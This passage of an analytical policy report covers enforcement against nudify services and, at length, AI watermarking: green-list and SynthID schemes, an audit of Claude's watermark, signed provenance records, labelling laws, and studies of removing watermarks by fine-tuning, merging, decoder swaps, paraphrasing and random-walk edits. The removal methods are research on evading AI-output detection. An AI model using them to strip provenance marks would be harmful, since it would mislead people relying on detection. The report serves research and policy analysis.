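| Civitai's rules of April 2025 | 451 new restricted models on Civitai in April | 446 in May |
| Civitai's ban on models of real people, May 2025 | 34,439 celebrity models in December 2024 | Over 5,000 reposted on Hugging Face; no comparable total |
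| Closure of MrDeepFakes, May 2025 | Over 650,000 users | No count of where they went |
| App-store removals, 2026 | 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store | Dozens removed; no figures for later use |
| US 48-hour removal rule, May 2026 | No baseline | No measure of its effect |
| EU ban, December 2026 | Over 38 million visits to leading sites in October | Nine of ten sites online on the first day |

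None of these figures measures how many people became victims, so the main reason to expect enforcement to work better against nudify services than against hackers is how the services operate.

A nudify service has to advertise to strangers, so investigators can find it too. Its owner needs regular income, so losing card payments or advertising can make the business unprofitable even while the site stays online. Someone who attacks a company with a private copy of GLM-5.3 has no customers to attract or charge. Ransomware gangs do have to collect money from victims, but only after the attack, so a payment firm that blocks a ransom does not prevent the break-in.

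The users differ too. Many customers of a nudify site want a quick result and don't know how to run a model. If the site disappears, some will look for another, but others will give up, as casual users of hosted models may do after a refusal. In the formula N · b · (1 − s), the share s who successfully switch should be lower for these people than for experienced attackers. It would fall further if app stores, search engines and payment firms acted together, because users who lost one site would then struggle to find another. Stopping casual users matters much more here than in hacking, because a teenager who would never learn to train a LoRA can still do great harm to a classmate.

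Much of the damage also depends on an audience, so a platform can limit it by removing a fake nude quickly, even if removal cannot undo the victim's distress. A software exploit, by contrast, can do its damage the first time it runs. Removal does not help when someone uses an image privately for blackmail, or when offenders generate abuse material at home and trade it in closed groups. Against those offenders, police work and laws against possession matter more than anything a payment firm can do.

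Biology falls somewhere between the two. A person who wants to build a pathogen needs no audience or customers, but may have to order DNA from a supplier that screens buyers. Most hackers don't need a supplier like that. They can rent servers from ordinary companies or use computers they have already broken into.

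## Watermarking when users control the model

A *watermark* is a hidden, machine-detectable signal placed in generated text, images or sound to show that a machine produced them. It is useful for spam, propaganda and forged news photographs, which people often can't recognize as machine-made. Platforms need it less for fake nudes, which they can take down without knowing which model made them. Large providers of hosted models now add watermarks to much of their output, and EU law has required such marking since August 2026. Someone who runs an open-weight model can usually leave the watermark out, and researchers have not yet found a way to build one into the weights so that it reliably survives further training.

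### The green-list scheme

Many text watermarks descend from the scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). It relies on the model often having several equally good ways to continue a sentence. Before the model picks each token, a program converts the previous token into a number that seeds a random number generator. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the program slightly raises the score of every green token. The model then picks a token as usual, but is more likely to pick a green one. If one word is nearly certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the higher scores make no difference.

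The same previous token always produces the same two lists. A detector that knows the rule can therefore rebuild the lists for any text and count the green tokens, without running the model. It then calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens, γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and G is the number of green tokens in the text. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will use about γT green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation around that number, so z measures how far the count lies above what chance would produce.

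If half the vocabulary is on the green list, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. If the detector counts 150, z is 50 divided by 7.07, or about 7.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which happens by chance about three times in 100,000. Shorter texts are much harder to detect. A 40-token message with the same 75% share of green tokens has a z of only 3.2 and would not be flagged.

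Watermark detection is far more precise than guessing from style. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, at 95% accuracy, would have wrongly flagged 49,500 of 990,000 human posts. A watermark detector with a threshold of 4 would wrongly flag about 30. In a test on 200-token texts, Kirchenbauer and colleagues still detected 98.4% of the watermarked ones. Most of those they missed were predictable passages, including some that the model had memorised from human writing.

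Light editing does not remove the watermark. A strict version of the scheme forbids red tokens altogether. Each token also determines the lists for the next one, so an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 of 1,000 tokens can turn at most 400 tokens red. That leaves at least 600 green tokens and a z-score of at least about 6.3.

### SynthID and signed records

The most widely used watermarking system is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which began with images in August 2023 and covered text and video by May 2024. Its text version draws several candidate tokens from the model and runs a knockout tournament between them, using a secret key and the preceding words to decide each round. To find out whether readers noticed, Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to part of Gemini's live traffic and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of unmarked answers, in an experiment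 covering nearly 20 million responses. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports that the ratings showed no statistically significant difference. The experiment measured quality and did not test how well the watermark resists deliberate removal.

By May 2026 Google had watermarked over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao as partners, with Apple to follow, and offers everyone a detector for images, video and audio. Anthropic adopted a version of the text scheme for Claude models released from 2 August 2026. Its key can show that Claude probably wrote or heavily edited a passage, but not that a person or another company's model wrote an unmarked one.

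Outsiders without the key have found Claude's watermark hard to confirm. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) asked models to write a string of digits and then pick one of four fruits. A watermark that depends on the preceding tokens should shift the choice in a consistent direction for each string. A published version of this test found no such shift in ten configurations on Claude Fable, which Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned version found a shift in Fable but not in two older, unmarked Claude models. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some strings than others, so the result was inconclusive under the audit's own rules. By 8 November Anthropic listed the two older models as marked too, and one of them then showed a shift of the same size. That makes a watermark the likelier explanation, though Desyatirikov also found that an unmarked open-weight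 model could produce a similar shift with long numbers. Anthropic promised a detection service in August, but the audit had no access to one.

Watermarks differ from signed provenance records, most of which follow an open standard called C2PA. A camera or program attaches a cryptographically signed note of origin to a file, without changing the picture itself. Any compatible software can read the note without a secret key, but the note is easily lost. OpenAI warns that uploads, format changes and screenshots can remove it, so the company also adds a SynthID watermark to its images.

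Signed records can help identify genuine photographs even when anyone can run an image generator, because they don't depend on the makers of fakes cooperating. Google's Pixel 10 phones sign photographs as the user takes them, according to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* (2026), and a newspaper could check that signature. The newspaper would still need to interpret the result carefully, since a signed photograph may show a screen or a staged scene, and most genuine photographs have no signature.

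### Why a downloaded model can skip the mark

In the green-list scheme and in SynthID's text version, the program that runs the model adds the watermark. The weights only supply a probability for each possible next token. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) explains that a person who has the weights can sample from those probabilities and get unmarked text. This takes no skill, because it is how a model normally runs.

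Stable Diffusion's original code stamped an invisible watermark on each picture after the model had finished it, and users could delete that step. Z.ai, itself an open-weight developer, acknowledges the problem in its framework with Concordia AI, where Tse and colleagues say that releasing weights "fundamentally undermines" reliable labelling and that users can also strip marks built into the weights.

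Building the watermark into a model's weights means users can't avoid it by simply deleting a separate watermarking step. For images, a method called Stable Signature fine-tunes the decoder, the part of the generator that turns an internal representation into a finished picture, so that every picture is marked. But someone who has an older, unmarked decoder that fits the same model can swap it in.

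The most common way to watermark text from a model that users control is to train the model on the output of a watermarked one until it reproduces the watermark. This is a form of distillation, so a hosted model's watermark might also leave traces in an unauthorised copy trained on its output, which could help the provider prove the copying.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) avoids most of the training by editing only the final layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for each token. The edit raises the scores of tokens on one of several green lists, chosen according to the meaning of the text so far, so a paraphrase tends to favour the same list. To detect the mark, the developer calculates how much more likely the text is under the marked model than under the original.

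The developer has to keep the original weights secret, because anyone who had both the original and the marked weights could subtract one from the other and recover the edit. Bakshi and colleagues accept that their method cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public, which rules out GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and every other unmarked model now in circulation.

### How marks in the weights survive

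People modify open-weight models all the time, usually with no thought of watermarks. Gloaguen and colleagues marked Llama-2-7B with five different methods and then made the changes that users commonly make. Compressing the model did little harm. Further training on general web text did a lot, and later teams have improved on the result without solving the problem:

| Study | Further training | Marked text detected before | Detected after | False-positive rate |
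|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, five methods | 500 steps on web text | 81–99% | 9–48% | 5% |
| Xue and colleagues, OpenMark | 300 steps | 92%, at a 1% false-positive rate | 70% | 5% |
| Xue and colleagues, OpenMark | 1,500 steps | 92%, at a 1% false-positive rate | 37% | 5% |
| Scharff and colleagues | Specialising in one subject | About 98% | 15–25% in that subject, 28–40% elsewhere | 1% |
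| Bakshi and colleagues, OpenStamp | Learning to follow instructions | Over 99% on news text | 100% on news text, 70% on answers to instructions | 1% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the teams used different models, training data and error rates. The false-positive rate is especially important. A detector that flags 5% of human writing and only 9% of marked text is close to useless. One that flags 37% of marked text at the same false-positive rate is still poor, because it would wrongly flag as many human posts as OpenAI's GPT-2 detector and catch far fewer machine-written ones.

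*OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the 70% and 37% figures. The watermark's pattern adapts during training to whatever the model learns easily, and the model is trained against the kinds of change most likely to erase the mark. The best earlier methods tested in the paper kept 48% detection after 300 steps and 23% after 1,500. *MarkTune* (2025), which trains a model to strengthen its watermark while preserving text quality, also reports strong resistance to changes in the weights.

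The OpenStamp figures look the most encouraging, but they come from ordinary instruction training. In a separate test, Bakshi and colleagues trained the model on web text to erase the mark, as an attacker might. Detection fell steadily over 2,500 steps for OpenStamp and every rival, though OpenStamp held up best. Those steps used about 60 million tokens, a fifth of what Deep Ignorance used in trying to restore missing biology to its filtered models. An attacker who instead wipes the final layer and retrains it faces a harder job. After 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity was still 352, against 15 for the marked version.

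*Model merging* is another common way to lose a watermark. A user combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, to get the strengths of each. Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. When Gloaguen and colleagues merged a watermarked model in equal parts with its unmarked original, detection of a learned green-list watermark fell from 99% to 50%. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, countered this by simulating a merge at every step of training. With one merging technique, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning still greatly weakened their watermarks, as the table shows.

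More training on watermarked text also helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 model on about 9 billion tokens of this text instead of 40 million. After 500 steps of later fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate was 97%, compared with 87% for the lighter training. After 2,500 steps, the advantage was between 6 and 11 points. Doing the same for a frontier model would be expensive for the developer, and many customers don't want the feature.

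### Whether anyone can make a watermark permanent

Even a watermark that no user can switch off may not survive changes to the finished text. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without clearly damaging the quality of the output. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can do two things. The first is to judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt. The second is to make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, repeated often enough, can lead to almost any other good answer.

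Under these assumptions, an attacker can remove the watermark by replacing a few words, keeping the change if the answer is no worse, and repeating. Only a small share of all good answers carry the watermark, so a long enough random walk among good answers will almost certainly end at one that doesn't. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme. The answer's meaning can also change, as long as its quality doesn't drop. For example, a student who wants to hide the origin of an essay needs only another essay that would get the same grade.

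Zhang and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B text watermarked with the green-list scheme, and the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals, but that comparison included only successful attacks. The same approach also removed two other text watermarks and two image watermarks, including Stable Signature.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, accept the proof but dispute that its assumptions hold in practice. They edited marked texts up to 1,000 times and asked language models which of two originals each had come from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, so the edits had not moved the texts nearly as far from the originals as the theory requires. Judging quality was also difficult, with the best automated judge scoring 77% on a measure of agreement with human reviewers. The attacks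 removed the watermark 26% of the time, but only about 10% of the time did they do so while keeping the text as good as before, as judged by people.

The 10% figure is better evidence about watermarks than the perfect score on tracing, because a text can keep the plot and structure of its original after losing the watermark. Both figures also depend on the models of early 2025. Zhang and colleagues expected their assumptions to become easier to meet as models improved, and an attacker in late 2026 can choose from much better automated judges.

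Simpler attacks may also work better. Bakshi and colleagues asked a language model to paraphrase watermarked text. Afterward they could still detect OpenStamp in 91% of cases on one model and 79% on another, but they could detect a learned green-list watermark in only about 60%. They did not have people check whether each paraphrase was as good as the original.

Both sides of the dispute accept that the attacker in these experiments has only a much weaker model than the one that wrote the text, and this condition matters more for misuse than the dispute does. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that anyone with a comparable model could generate new text instead of altering the marked text. In 2023 few people had such a model at home or on rented servers, but open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months. Someone who wants unmarked propaganda can therefore generate it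 with a model that doesn't add a watermark.

### Labelling rules in December 2026

The European Union, California and China all require some marking of AI-generated material, but they place the duty on different companies:

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | How it treats published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Make the output detectable by software, as far as technically feasible | The Act's open-source exemption does not cover this duty |
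| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of systems with over a million monthly users | Put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and offer a free detector | Licensees must keep the disclosure feature; a 2025 amendment adds download sites from January 2027 |
| China's labelling measures | Online services that generate or distribute content for the public | Add visible labels, and hidden ones in file metadata | Cover companies that offer the model as a public service, with no separate duty for publishing weights |

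The European duty began on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for systems already on the market. About 190 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to comply. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, new Claude models mark their text worldwide from launch. Anthropic has no durable way to limit the mark to Europe, so a European rule has changed what American and Asian users receive.

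People who publish AI text have a narrower duty. In the EU, they generally have to disclose its origin only if it informs the public about certain matters of public interest, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Even then, they don't have to if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A company can therefore lawfully publish an article that is marked but not labelled.

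In principle, the European rule covers open models. A firm that builds a public chatbot on GLM-5.3 for European customers must mark the output, whoever trained the model. It can do that on its own servers, as Anthropic does. The rule has much less effect on a person who runs the same weights at home to produce fake reviews, since nobody else sees the model running. It is also debatable what the phrase "as far as technically feasible" requires a developer to build into weights, since further training weakens every known method.

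Under California's amendment, from January 2027, sites that offer model weights or source code for download may not knowingly provide a generative system that fails to add the required disclosures. This could affect how Hugging Face handles image generators, but not most language models, because the law does not cover text. China's measures forbid people to remove or forge labels maliciously. They do let a service supply unlabelled content to a user who asks for it and accepts responsibility, provided the service keeps a record for at least six months. Investigators can use that record as a lead, but a privately run model would leave no such record.

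### What a watermark is good for

Watermarks work well when no one involved has a reason to remove them. A developer can use them to keep machine-written text out of the data for its next model. A search engine can label images from Google's and OpenAI's tools, and a teacher can catch a student who pastes in an answer unchanged. Zhang and colleagues, who proved the impossibility result, list similar uses for weaker watermarks and think these watermarks can make mass-produced misinformation more expensive.

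A missing watermark is much weaker evidence than a detected one. Suppose an editor thinks a photograph is as likely to be fake as real. If 90% of such fakes carried a detectable mark, finding none would lower the probability of a fake from 50% to 9%. If only 20% carried one, the probability would fall only to 44%. These percentages are invented, but deliberate deception is closer to the 20% case, because a forger will choose a tool that leaves no mark. Widespread marking could even make matters worse if people came to assume that anything unmarked was genuine.

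The presence of a mark can also mislead. Google's detector reports whether Google's tools created or edited an image, so someone could run an authentic photograph through one of those tools and then cite the mark as evidence of forgery. A mark built into open weights shows which family of models produced a text, but not who ran the model or whether they had removed its refusals.

Watermarks do not prevent cyberattacks or the construction of biological weapons. An exploit still runs if a detector can trace it to a model, and a laboratory procedure works equally well with a watermark in its wording. Code also offers few choices between equally good tokens, so Anthropic expects less watermarking in code than in prose, except in places such as comments.

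A watermark could at most help investigators after misuse has occurred. If the attackers' scripts in October's PHP2Shell break-ins had carried a detectable watermark, investigators might have learned which provider to ask. Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user, however, so they would still have needed the provider's logs to identify an account. An attacker who ran an unmarked model privately would have left no watermark and no provider logs.
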